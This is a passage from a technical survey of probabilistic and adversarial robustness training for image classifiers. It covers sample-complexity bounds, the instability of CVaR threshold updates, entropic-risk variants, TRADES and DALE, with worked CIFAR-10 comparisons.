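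The impossibility result requires infinitely many possible perturbations. If there are only $K$, $N$ inputs have at most $NK$ perturbed versions, and a class with VC dimension 1 can label that many points in at most $NK+1$ ways. To produce every pattern of losses on the $N$ inputs, the class would need at least $2^N$ labellings. With $K=100$, that is possible for $N=9$ but not for $N=10$. For any class $\mathcal{H}$, Raman and colleagues show that the VC dimension of the losses is at most of order $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\ln K$, so minimizing the training loss works at any tolerance.

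This result applies to digital images. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 options, so $K=17^{3072}$ and $\ln K\approx 8{,}700$. The bound is then several thousand times the one for ordinary learning. Part of this growth is unavoidable for proper learners, since Montasser and colleagues note that some classes require a factor of order $\log K$.

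### Losses without a jump

The quantile loss causes trouble because its jump at $\rho$ lets an arbitrarily small region change the outcome. Raman and colleagues prove that proper learning works for losses that change gradually. With labels $\pm1$, they define the robust margin of $h$ at $(x,y)$ as

$$t = y\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[h(x+\delta)] = 1-2s$$

where $s$ is the share of perturbations that $h$ gets wrong. The margin is 1 if the model is right on all perturbations and $-1$ if it is wrong on all of them. A loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the margin if changing $t$ by some amount changes the loss by at most $L$ times that amount. For every such loss, minimizing the training loss over $\mathcal{H}$ comes within $\kappa$ of the best model, with probability at least $1-\beta$, once $N$ is of order

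$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\,L^2\ln(L/\kappa)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\kappa^2}$$

(One lemma in the paper has $\beta$ instead of $\kappa$ inside the first logarithm, but its proof gives this version.) The argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can fit random labels on the training inputs, and has three steps.

1. Fix one perturbation and apply it to all the training inputs. The result is another set of $N$ points, and the VC dimension limits how well $\mathcal{H}$ can fit random labels on it.
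2. The robust margin averages the classifier's answers over perturbations. Choosing the best classifier for this average can't fit the random labels better than choosing the best classifier separately for each perturbation and then averaging. So the margins fit random labels no better than the original class does.
3. Applying an $L$-Lipschitz loss to the margins multiplies the complexity by at most $L$.

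The perturbation distribution doesn't appear in the bound, so it may be as complicated as one likes.

$L$ is 1/2 for the noise-averaged 0-1 loss, which equals $s$. It is $1/(2\rho)$ for the CVaR of the 0-1 loss, which is the ramp $\min\{s/\rho,1\}$, so $L$ is 50 at a 1% tolerance. Replacing the quantile with CVaR therefore removes a statistical obstacle as well as a computational one. However, the theorem doesn't directly cover the training algorithm, which uses the CVaR of cross-entropy. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the tolerance shrinks. At a 1% tolerance, $L^2$ is 2,500 for the ramp, compared with 0.25 for noise training.

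A finite VC dimension is again sufficient but not necessary. Raman and colleagues consider the classifiers $\mathrm{sign}(\sin\omega x)$, which have an infinite VC dimension because a high enough frequency $\omega$ can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. The perturbation multiplies $x$ by a random number between $-1$ and 1. Positive and negative outputs then cancel, so the average output is 0 for all nonzero $\omega$ and $x$. As in Robey and colleagues' example, learning is easy because the perturbations erase almost all differences between the models.

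### Sandwich uniform convergence

A user who wants a stated tolerance still needs the quantile loss. Raman and colleagues recover a guarantee for it by allowing some slack: they judge the learned model at a tolerance $\rho$ but compare it with the best model at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*$. Take $\rho=0.02$ and $\rho^*=0.01$. Between the two quantile losses lies the ramp

$$\tilde\ell = \min\Big\{1,\ \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{s-0.01}{0.01}\Big\}\Big\}$$

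| Share of failures $s$ | Loss at 2% tolerance | Ramp | Loss at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ramp rises by 1 as $s$ rises by 0.01 and the margin falls by 0.02, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to the margin is 50. Training error and true error therefore converge for the ramp as the number of training examples grows, but they may not for either quantile loss.

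The learner chooses the classifier $\hat h$ with the lowest 1% loss on the training data, without using the ramp. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in the class with the lowest true risk at 1%. With a large enough sample, the following steps hold.

1. The true risk of $\hat h$ at 2% is at most its true ramp risk, because the ramp is never below the 2% loss.
2. Its true ramp risk is at most its ramp loss on the training data plus $\kappa/2$, by uniform convergence.
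3. Its ramp loss on the training data is at most its 1% loss there, because the ramp is never above the 1% loss.
4. Its 1% loss on the training data is at most that of $h^*$, because $\hat h$ has the lowest.
5. The 1% loss of $h^*$ on the training data is at most its true risk plus $\kappa/2$. This step concerns a single fixed classifier, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough.

Together, these imply that the learned model's risk at the 2% tolerance is at most the lowest achievable risk at 1%, plus $\kappa$. Raman and colleagues call the method sandwich uniform convergence. It works for any two losses with a well-behaved loss between them, even if that middle loss can't be computed.

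Suppose the best model in the class misses the 1% tolerance on 5% of inputs, and let $\kappa=0.05$. The learned model then misses the 2% tolerance on at most 10% of inputs. It may miss the 1% tolerance on far more than 10%, and the impossibility result shows that for some classes a proper learner can't prevent this.

In general, the required number of examples is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})}{(\rho-\rho^*)^2}\ln\frac{1}{(\rho-\rho^*)\kappa}+\ln\frac1\beta\right)$$

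Halving the gap between the tolerances roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The theorem leaves out the constant factor. Without it, the Lipschitz bound with $L=50$, $\kappa=\beta=0.05$ and a VC dimension of 1 is about 7 million examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the VC dimension of a deep network is far larger than 1. The theorem establishes that a finite sample is enough, but it doesn't predict how a real network will perform. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of a loss that gives no useful gradient.

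The same argument with $\rho^*=0$ gives a result about adversarial training. Let the learner minimize the adversarial loss exactly on the training data. Its model's risk at tolerance $\rho$ is then at most the lowest adversarial risk in the class plus $\kappa$, for a sample of order

$$\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})}{\rho^2}\ln\frac{1}{\rho\kappa}+\ln\frac1\beta\right)$$

This bound holds for any fixed perturbation distribution on the set, even if the learner doesn't know the distribution. For a fixed sample size, one can also solve the bound for the tolerance it guarantees. A tolerance ten times stricter takes roughly 100 times as many examples. The guarantee's weakness is that it compares the learned model with the best model's performance under attack. If the best model in the class fails under attack on 30% of inputs, the learned model can miss a lenient tolerance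 on 30% of inputs without violating the theorem.

### Competing at a larger radius

One can also keep the worst-case loss and put the slack in the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) introduced this setting, in which the learner faces perturbations of radius $r$ but competes with the best model at the larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$:

$$\mathrm{AR}_r(\hat h)\ \le\ \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{AR}_{(1+\gamma)r}(h)+\kappa$$

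The "tolerance" in the title is the extra radius $\gamma$, not a permitted share of failures. At $\gamma=0.1$, a model that must withstand changes of up to 8/255 is compared with models that withstand changes of up to 8.8/255.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, prove that for any limit on $\gamma$, there is a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with this slack. The construction by Montasser and colleagues shows why to expect this. If every bad point lies within distance $r$ of its input, and the inputs are so far apart that even the larger balls don't overlap, then each classifier fails at exactly the same inputs at both radii. Measuring the competing classifiers at the larger radius therefore doesn't make them easier to match. In the sandwich argument, by contrast, a small bad region can cause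 a failure at 1% but not at 2%.

Proper learning does work at a larger radius under an extra assumption. According to Raman and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) showed that minimizing the adversarial training loss over a larger perturbation set is enough if the classifiers meet a regularity condition. Raman and colleagues use a similar condition, which requires every perturbed input to lie in a small ball on which the classifier gives the same answer throughout. This rules out isolated bad points. Linear classifiers satisfy the condition because every point of a half-space lies in some ball that stays inside the half-space. For these classifiers, a learner facing radius $r$ can compete with the best model at radius $3r$. Raman and colleagues describe the required sample as close to that of ordinary learning, but their bound is of order $d^2$ in $d$ dimensions, while ordinary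 learning needs order $d$.

Without any such condition, Ashtiani and colleagues use a learner that is almost proper. In the realizable case, it first finds a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that is robust on the training data at radius $(1+\gamma)r$. It then smooths this classifier by labeling each point $z$ with the classifier's majority answer over the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$, which removes isolated bad points.

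If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some $z$ within distance $r$ of an input, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around $z$. That small ball lies inside the larger ball around the input and takes up a share $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^d$ of its volume. So any failure of the smoothed classifier corresponds to a region of errors with at least half that share. A finite set of test points can hit every region of this size, which brings the problem back to the case of finitely many perturbations. The sample complexity is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

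$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\big(\ln\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+d\ln(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\kappa}$$

The bound is nearly linear in the VC dimension, whereas the general bound for improper learners can be exponential in it. For an input of CIFAR-10 size, the term $d\ln(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 2,100 at $\gamma=1$ and 7,400 at $\gamma=0.1$. A second version replaces the vote with the answer at the nearest point of a grid, which removes the $\ln\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ term from the bound and adds one of order $d\ln d$. This version also works when no classifier in the class is perfect, but with $\kappa^2$ in the denominator.

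Smoothing also turns probabilistic robustness at a strict enough tolerance into worst-case robustness at a smaller radius. If a model is wrong on less than half of that share of the larger ball, its smoothed version withstands every perturbation of radius $r$. But at $\gamma=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the tolerance would have to be about $10^{-925}$, which is too small to check by sampling.

The dependence on $d$ comes from the geometry of balls in ordinary space. The original analysis of this setting requires a doubling metric, one in which any ball can be covered by a fixed number of balls of half its radius. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) removes this condition. Its bound holds in any metric space and depends instead on how many small balls it takes to cover the input space.

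Labels are often harder to get than inputs, and the larger radius also reduces the number of labels needed. With enough unlabelled examples, that number depends mainly on a dimension that can be far smaller than the VC dimension: the largest number of inputs whose *entire* perturbation balls the class can label in every possible way. In the realizable case, Ashtiani and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every labelling of the unlabelled inputs, keeps one classifier for each labelling that some classifier fits robustly, and uses the labelled examples to choose among these classifiers. But 100 unlabelled inputs already have about $10^{30}$ possible labellings, too many to try in practice.

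## Training on randomly drawn perturbations

The sample guarantees for CVaR and the quantile loss assume that a learner finds the exact minimum of its training loss. A real training algorithm can't evaluate that loss exactly, because each example has too many possible perturbations. It has to estimate the loss from a few random draws and repeat the estimate as the weights change. One draw per example is enough to estimate the mean loss, but a reliable estimate of the loss on the worst 1% of perturbations can take hundreds.

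### Noise training with one draw

In the version of noise training that Wang and colleagues recommend, each example $x_j$ in a batch of $B$ gets a single random perturbation $\delta_j$. Everything else is the same as in ordinary training, and the gradient for the weight update is

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_j+\delta_j, y_j)$$

A single draw gives very little information about a single example. If a network fails on 1% of the perturbations of an image, a random draw will miss the failures 99 times out of 100. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why training works anyway. First, the expected value of $g$ equals the gradient of the noise-averaged loss, so the errors at different examples tend to cancel over a large dataset. Second, most of the total loss comes from a small group of inputs where the network is fragile. At the robust inputs, the relative error of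 the estimate may be huge, but the loss is so small that the error hardly affects the total.

For a fixed amount of computation, one draw per example is in fact the best choice. Suppose that a training step can process $K$ perturbed inputs, made up of $C$ draws for each of $K/C$ examples. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the mean loss between examples, and $V_w$ the average variance of the loss over the perturbations of one example. The variance of the batch average is then

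$$\frac{C\,V_b + V_w}{K}$$

which is smallest at $C=1$. A new example brings in a new input and a new perturbation, but another draw at an old example brings in only the perturbation.

This argument depends on averaging. The loss at one randomly drawn perturbation is an unbiased estimate of the mean loss, but a single draw has no separate tail. If we estimate CVaR from one draw per example, the estimate equals the loss at that draw for any tolerance, and the method reduces to training with random noise.

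### Algorithm 1, line by line

Robey and colleagues train on CVaR through the formula that minimizes over a threshold $\alpha$. Their Algorithm 1 gives each example its own threshold $\alpha_j$ and handles a batch as follows:

1. Draw $M$ perturbations for each example and compute the loss on each of them.
2. Count the losses that are at least $\alpha_j$. If there are $k_j$ of them, the estimated slope of the CVaR formula at $\alpha_j$ is $1 - k_j/(\rho M)$.
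3. Move the threshold against the slope, with step size $\eta_\alpha$:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j - \eta_\alpha\Big(1-\frac{k_j}{\rho M}\Big)$$

4. Do steps 1 to 3 $T$ times, with new perturbations each time.
5. Hold the thresholds fixed and compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of

$$\frac{1}{\rho M B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(L(\theta, x_j+\delta_k, y_j)-\alpha_j\big)_+$$

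6. Take one step against this gradient and go on to the next batch.

In step 5, a loss below the threshold contributes nothing. A loss above it contributes its full gradient, multiplied by $1/(\rho M B)$.

With $\rho=0.1$ and $M=20$, the tail should contain two draws. Suppose 18 of the losses are 0.1, the other two are 1 and 5, and $\alpha_j=0.5$. Two losses are above the threshold, so the slope is $1-2/2=0$ and the threshold does not change. The CVaR estimate is $0.5+(0.5+4.5)/2=3$, which is the mean of the two large losses. Only those two draws affect the weights.

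Robey and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the number of draws $M$ and the number of threshold steps $T$. More draws gave more robust networks, so they used $M=20$ throughout. Because 20 was the largest value they tried, their search doesn't show that it is enough. Using more than ten threshold steps brought no significant improvement. The threshold step size was $\eta_\alpha=1$. The paper doesn't give the starting value of $\alpha_j$ or the $\rho$ used for its main results.

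### Why small tolerances are unstable

At $\rho=0.01$ and $M=20$, $\rho M$ is 0.2, so the threshold update becomes

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j - 1 + 5k_j$$

The threshold falls by 1 if no loss reaches it, rises by 4 if one does and rises by 9 if two do. At the correct threshold, the expected number of tail draws is 0.2, so the average change is zero. But 82% of updates have no tail draw and lower the threshold by 1, and the standard deviation of a single update is 2.2. A cross-entropy below 0.69 already guarantees a correct answer, so updates this large move the threshold past the whole range where it would be useful.

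If the threshold ends above all 20 losses, the example has no effect on the weights. If it ends below all of them, every draw contributes to the gradient, which is 100 times as large as in noise training. The next update then raises the threshold by $-1+5\times 20=99$.

If $\alpha_j$ starts at zero, this happens immediately, because cross-entropy is positive. The first update takes $\alpha_j$ to 99 and the next nine bring it down to 90. A loss of 90 would mean the network gave the true label a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so in practice no draw contributes and the weights don't move. The table repeats this calculation for all eight values of $\rho$ that Robey and colleagues tried, with $M=20$, $T=10$, $\eta_\alpha=1$, $\alpha_j$ starting at zero and all losses between 0 and 1.

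| $\rho$ | Expected tail draws | Chance of none | $\alpha_j$ after ten steps | Draws that count | Gradient relative to noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% | 90 | none | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 36% | 10 | none | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 12% | 0 | all | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0001% | 0 | all | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 0 | all | 1 |
| 2 | – | – | −5 | all | 1/2 |
| 3 | – | – | −6.7 | all | 1/3 |
| 4 | – | – | −7.5 | all | 1/4 |

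None of the first four rows gives a proper tail average. The rows for 0.1 and 0.5 also depend on $T$ being exactly ten, because nine steps would leave both thresholds at 1 and no draw would count.

Robey and colleagues trained networks over a range of $\rho$, so their implementation presumably scales the threshold step in some way that the printed algorithm omits. Changing the starting value would not help much, since the threshold would still fall by 1 at a time until it was below the losses and then jump. A smaller step lowers the threshold too slowly. With $\eta_\alpha=0.01$ and $\rho=0.01$, the first update takes $\alpha_j$ to 0.99, and nine more lower it only to 0.90, still far above a quantile of, say, 0.1.

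They also report that adversarial accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell as $\rho$ decreased, and take this as confirmation that the algorithm moves towards the worst case. Bungert and colleagues also found the loss of clean accuracy when they reran the original objective, but the gain in robustness is doubtful. In *PRBench*, a CVaR-trained network kept 33.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack but 0.0% under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximizes a different loss. The network was still vulnerable to perturbations that PGD had failed to find.

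### How many draws a tolerance needs

One can avoid the threshold steps by drawing the $M$ perturbations once and sorting their losses, since the best threshold for that sample is one of the sorted values. This is stable, but when $\rho M \le 1$, the estimated CVaR is the largest loss in the sample, regardless of the step size. With 20 draws, tolerances of 5%, 1% and 0.1% would therefore all train the model to minimize the largest of the 20 losses.

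On average, 1 in 21 perturbations is at least as bad as the worst of 20 draws, so using the worst draw amounts to a tolerance of about 5%. In the earlier example of 95 losses of 0.1, four of 1 and one of 5, the largest loss in 20 draws averages 1.41, whereas CVaR is 1.8 at $\rho=0.05$ and 5 at $\rho=0.01$.

A rule for $M$ follows from the number of draws that land in the worst share $\rho$, which has mean $\rho M$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{M\rho(1-\rho)}$. To get at least one tail draw with 95% probability, we need

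$$M \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\rho)} \approx \frac{3}{\rho}$$

This requires 29 draws at $\rho=0.1$, 59 at 0.05 and 299 at 0.01. One tail draw is too few to estimate a threshold well. Setting $M=10/\rho$ gives ten on average, though the number typically varies by about a third. At a 1% tolerance, this means 1,000 draws per example. Twenty draws meet the one-draw requirement only for tolerances of 14% or more, and the ten-draw requirement only for tolerances of 50% or more.

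Large batches reduce the error in the gradient, but they don't remove the need for these draws. If every $\alpha_j$ were already correct, the gradient in step 5 would be unbiased and its errors would cancel across examples, as in noise training. A batch of 128 examples with 20 draws each contains about 26 tail draws at $\rho=0.01$, which is tolerable. But each example has its own threshold, so an error in one threshold doesn't cancel against errors in the others.

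One possible solution is to store each threshold and adjust it in small steps throughout training. Robey and colleagues made 115 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, so 20 draws per pass would add up to 2,300 per image. But the network changes during training, so the losses from early draws become out of date.

### Tolerances of 1 and above

Half of the values in the search grid for $\rho$ are 1 or more. A tolerance of 1 allows the model to fail on every perturbation, and a tolerance of 4 is meaningless. The algorithm still runs with these values, and its behavior follows from the threshold update.

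1. At most $M$ losses can reach the threshold, so $k_j/(\rho M) \le 1/\rho \le 1$. The estimated slope is never negative, and the threshold can never rise.
2. Cross-entropy is never negative. A threshold that starts at 0 therefore stays at or below every loss, and all $M$ draws count.
3. Once all draws count, subtracting $\alpha_j$ has no effect on the gradient with respect to the weights, which becomes

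$$\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{MB}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_j+\delta_k, y_j)$$

This is noise training with $M$ draws per example and a gradient divided by $\rho$. For $\rho>1$, the threshold doesn't need to start at zero. It falls by at least $1-1/\rho$ per step, so it eventually drops below the losses from any starting point. It then keeps falling towards minus infinity, because the CVaR formula has no minimum when $\rho>1$.

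Dividing the gradient by $\rho$ can still change the trained network. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Robey and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0035. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the usual implementation adds a decay term to the gradient of the loss without dividing that term by $\rho$. With that implementation, training at $\rho=4$ is the same as noise training with a learning rate of 0.0025 and a weight decay of 0.014. On MNIST they used Adadelta, an optimizer that rescales gradients by their recent size, so the division should make almost no difference there.

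These calculations would explain why larger values of $\rho$ tended to give higher ProbAcc. Robey and colleagues selected $\rho$ by cross-validation, so their published results may well come from one of the four largest values, in which case the networks credited to CVaR are noise-trained networks.

One apparent objection is that in the CIFAR-10 results, the paper's noise-trained baseline met the 1% tolerance on only 79.19% of all test images, compared with 88.55% for Algorithm 1. If $\rho$ was 1 or more, the difference can't come from emphasis on the tail. It would have to come from the 20 draws per image, the changed balance between loss and weight decay, or some weakness in the baseline. The baseline does look weak, since its accuracy on randomly perturbed images was no better than that of ordinary training (91.15% against 91.31%), whereas the noise training of Wang and colleagues raised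 that accuracy by three points. In *PRBench*, noise training with one draw also met the 1% tolerance more often than CVaR, on 94.9% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images against 92.56%.

Noise training with 20 draws, tuned over the same learning rates and weight decays, would have been the right comparison. Without it, the published results don't show that CVaR contributed anything.

### Counting the passes

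Robey and colleagues claim that their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training because the objective it minimizes over the threshold is convex. But evaluating the slope of that objective even once takes $M$ forward passes through the network.

A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient and takes about twice as long. Ten-step PGD needs eleven of each. Algorithm 1 needs $TM$ forward passes for the thresholds. Step 5 then needs only $M$ backward passes if it reuses the last set of draws.

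| Method, per example and weight update | Forward | Backward | Cost in ordinary training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, or noise with one draw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Noise training, 20 draws | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Algorithm 1, $M=20$, $T=1$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Algorithm 1, $M=20$, $T=10$ | 200 | 20 | 80 |

Algorithm 1 takes about seven times as much computation as PGD with ten threshold steps, and nearly twice as much with one. In *PRBench*, CVaR training took about 20 times as long as ordinary training and twice as long as PGD, which is consistent with a single threshold step. Algorithm 1 does have the practical advantage that a graphics processor can handle the $M$ draws in parallel, while PGD's steps must run one after another.

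With $T=10$, a better use of the 200 forward passes would be to draw 200 perturbations at once, sort their losses, and run the backward pass only for the two worst. Including a repeated forward pass for those two, this takes about as much compute as 69 ordinary steps, compared with 80 for Algorithm 1, and it actually estimates the worst 1%, though noisily.

### The entropic variant with stochastic search

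In *PRASS* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced CVaR with entropic value at risk and let the perturbation distribution adapt during training. They prefer the entropic measure because it depends on all the losses, not only those in the tail. It also removes CVaR's abrupt threshold. For a fixed exponent $\zeta$, the gradient is that of the tilted loss at $t=\zeta$, so a draw with loss $Z_k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\zeta Z_k}$. The weights sum to 1, so an example can't drop out of training because its threshold is too high, and its gradient can't suddenly be multiplied by 100. With 18 losses of 0.1, one of 1, one of 5 and $\zeta=1.2$, the largest loss gets 94% of the weight and the 18 small ones share about 5%.

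Having too few draws is still a problem. If $\rho M\le 1$ and one chooses the best $\zeta$ for the sample, $\zeta$ grows without limit and the estimate tends to the largest loss drawn. With twenty draws, tolerances of 1% and 5% therefore lead to the same estimate here too.

The stochastic search addresses this by drawing perturbations where losses are high. Zhang and colleagues start from a Gaussian around each input and adjust its parameters to raise the expected value of $e^{\zeta Z}$. For a Gaussian with fixed spread, one round of the search works like this:

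1. Draw $M$ perturbations around the current mean $m$ and compute their losses.
2. Give each draw the weight $S(e^{\zeta Z_k})$ divided by the sum of all the weights, where $S$ is a non-decreasing function that controls how strongly the search favours high losses.
3. Move $m$ towards the weighted average of the draws.

Suppose the perturbation is a single number, the mean is 0, and the draws −1, 0 and 2 have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2. With $\zeta=1$ and $S(u)=u$, the weights are 11%, 13% and 76%, and a full step moves the mean to 1.41. After several such rounds, the algorithm updates the network on perturbations from the adapted distribution. The search needs only forward passes, because it never takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

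The drawback is that the tolerance becomes less clear, because a 1% tolerance now refers to a distribution that differs from input to input and changes with the network. If the search could choose any distribution, the objective would become adversarial risk, but in practice it stays far from that. The weighted average of $M$ draws can move the mean only in directions that those draws span, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the trained networks had an adversarial accuracy of about 5%.

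The formulas also leave some doubt about which objective the networks were trained to minimize. The printed training objective divides by $1-\rho$, but entropic value at risk at tail share $\rho$ requires dividing by $\rho$. With the formula as printed, a tolerance of 1% gives an objective close to the mean. In the example with 100 perturbations, it would be 0.27 instead of 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 200 random perturbations per test image, and also reran the method of Robey and colleagues at two fixed tolerances. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with ProbAcc taken over all test images:

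| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.58% | 85.73% | 82.34% |
| CVaR, $\rho=0.01$ | 88.47% | 81.18% | 78.67% |
| CVaR, $\rho=0.1$ | 90.00% | 84.12% | 82.07% |
| Entropic, $\rho=0.01$ | 91.99% | 89.95% | 89.07% |
| Entropic, $\rho=0.1$ | 92.21% | 90.51% | 88.52% |

The entropic method is clearly ahead, and CVaR does worse than ordinary training on every measure in the table. CVaR's poor result is expected of Algorithm 1 at small $\rho$, so the comparison may reflect that setting more than CVaR itself. Robey and colleagues, who chose $\rho$ by cross-validation, reported a ProbAcc(0.05) of 90.63% for CVaR, 6.4 points above their ordinary network. The better of the two entropic networks is 6.7 points above the ordinary network it was compared with.

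On CIFAR-100, both methods beat ordinary training by a wide margin. At the 5% tolerance, the entropic networks passed on about 63% of images, the CVaR networks on between 59% and 60%, and the ordinary network on 45.30%. The paper contains some numerical errors. One table shows the ordinary CIFAR-100 network passing more often at a 1% tolerance than at 10%, which is impossible, and a second table lists the same two numbers for 10% and 5%. The text reports a gain in clean accuracy of around 50% over ordinary training on one of the datasets, but the largest gain in the tables is 4.5 points, on CIFAR-100.

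Zhang and colleagues also argue that their objective carries over better from training to test data than adversarial risk does. Their bound on the generalization gap grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, but it contains the factor $e^{c\zeta}$, where $c$ is the largest possible loss. With $c=5$, $\zeta=1.2$, 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is about 6.6, which is more than the largest possible loss. The corresponding term in Wang and colleagues' bound for noise training is 0.09.

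In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarial accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell by 31 points from training to test images, while the clean accuracy of the entropic network fell by 7. Those are different measures, and the gap was much smaller when both networks were compared on ProbAcc(0.01), which fell by 15.8 points for the PGD-trained network and 11.5 for the entropic one. The experiments didn't include noise training, so they don't show whether the entropic objective and the search achieve more than training on one random draw per example would.

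## Training on perturbations found by search

Networks trained on randomly drawn perturbations have almost no robustness to PGD attacks. Other methods still search for adversarial perturbations. Some balance the loss on these perturbations against the clean loss, and others change which ones they use for training.

### A weighted sum of two losses

The simplest compromise adds the clean loss and the adversarial loss, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

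$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-w)\,L(\theta,x,y) + w\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

This is ordinary training at $w=0$ and adversarial training at $w=1$. Values in between set how much the adversarial loss must fall to justify a rise in the clean loss. At $w=0.5$, a change to the weights that raises the clean loss by 0.1 is worthwhile if it lowers the adversarial loss by more than 0.1. At $w=0.8$, it only has to lower the adversarial loss by more than 0.025.

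An exchange rate doesn't tell the user what clean loss to expect, because that depends on which models are available. Suppose there are only three:

| Model | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The weighted sum is lowest for A when $w$ is below 0.25 and for C when $w$ is above it, so a tiny change in $w$ around that value can triple the clean loss. B never has the lowest sum, although it is the best choice for a user who can accept a clean loss of 0.5 but not 0.6.

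### TRADES

The adversarial loss in the weighted sum partly repeats the clean loss, since an input that the model gets wrong when clean also has a high loss under attack. TRADES avoids this by following the split of adversarial error into clean error and boundary error. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels at $x$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

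where KL is the relative entropy, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two lists are the same. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the price of a change in the prediction. A common value is 6.

In a two-class problem, if the network gives the true label 90% probability on the clean input and 60% under attack, the clean loss is 0.105 and the penalty before weighting is 0.226. If it gives the true label 20% on both, the clean loss is 1.609 and the penalty is zero, so only the clean loss helps correct the mistake.

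The penalty doesn't use the true label, so TRADES can discourage a correct answer on a perturbed copy when the network gets the clean input wrong. For example, if the network gives the true label 20% on the clean input but 80% on the perturbed copy, the penalty is 0.832. MART, a related method, uses the adversarial cross-entropy as its main loss. *PRBench* describes MART's penalty as the same relative entropy multiplied by one minus the probability of the true label, which puts more weight on misclassified examples.

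TRADES and PGD training search for perturbations differently and minimize different losses, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. *PRBench* therefore adds a diagnostic variant that searches for the largest change in prediction, as TRADES does, but trains on the cross-entropy at the perturbation it finds.

Some researchers doubt that a model should resist every change in its prediction. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, dispute the usual explanation that accuracy suffers because networks don't learn hard adversarial examples well enough. They argue that a network has learned those examples better than the ones it resists, as measured by how consistent its response is. They would prefer the response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows.

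### A limit on the clean loss

DALE, short for dual adversarial learning, lets the user set the clean loss directly. Robey and four co-authors proposed it in 2021, and it forms the first chapter of his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The problem has a constraint instead of a weight:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\le b$$

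The parameter $b$ is the highest acceptable clean loss. (The thesis writes it as $\rho$, but it has nothing to do with a share of tolerated failures.) To enforce the limit, the algorithm adds the clean loss to the objective with a multiplier $\nu\ge 0$, and adjusts $\nu$ after each batch:

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \nu+\eta_\nu\,(\text{clean loss on the batch}-b)\big\}$$

If the limit is 0.5, the batch has a clean loss of 0.6 and the step size $\eta_\nu$ is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.01. It keeps rising while the clean loss is above the limit and falls when the loss is below it. DALE also adds random noise to each step of its search, a technique called Langevin sampling, so that the perturbations spread over the region of high loss.

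The thesis reports CIFAR-10 experiments with two network sizes, in which a looser limit lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. It also tests the algorithm without updating $\nu$, which makes the objective a weighted sum again because the fixed multiplier acts as a weight.

Since the multiplier only adjusts a weight, it doesn't reach model B in the example either. With $b=0.5$, $\nu$ would rise while training favoured C and fall while it favoured A, eventually fluctuating around 3. Large networks can represent many intermediate models, so such gaps may matter little in practice.

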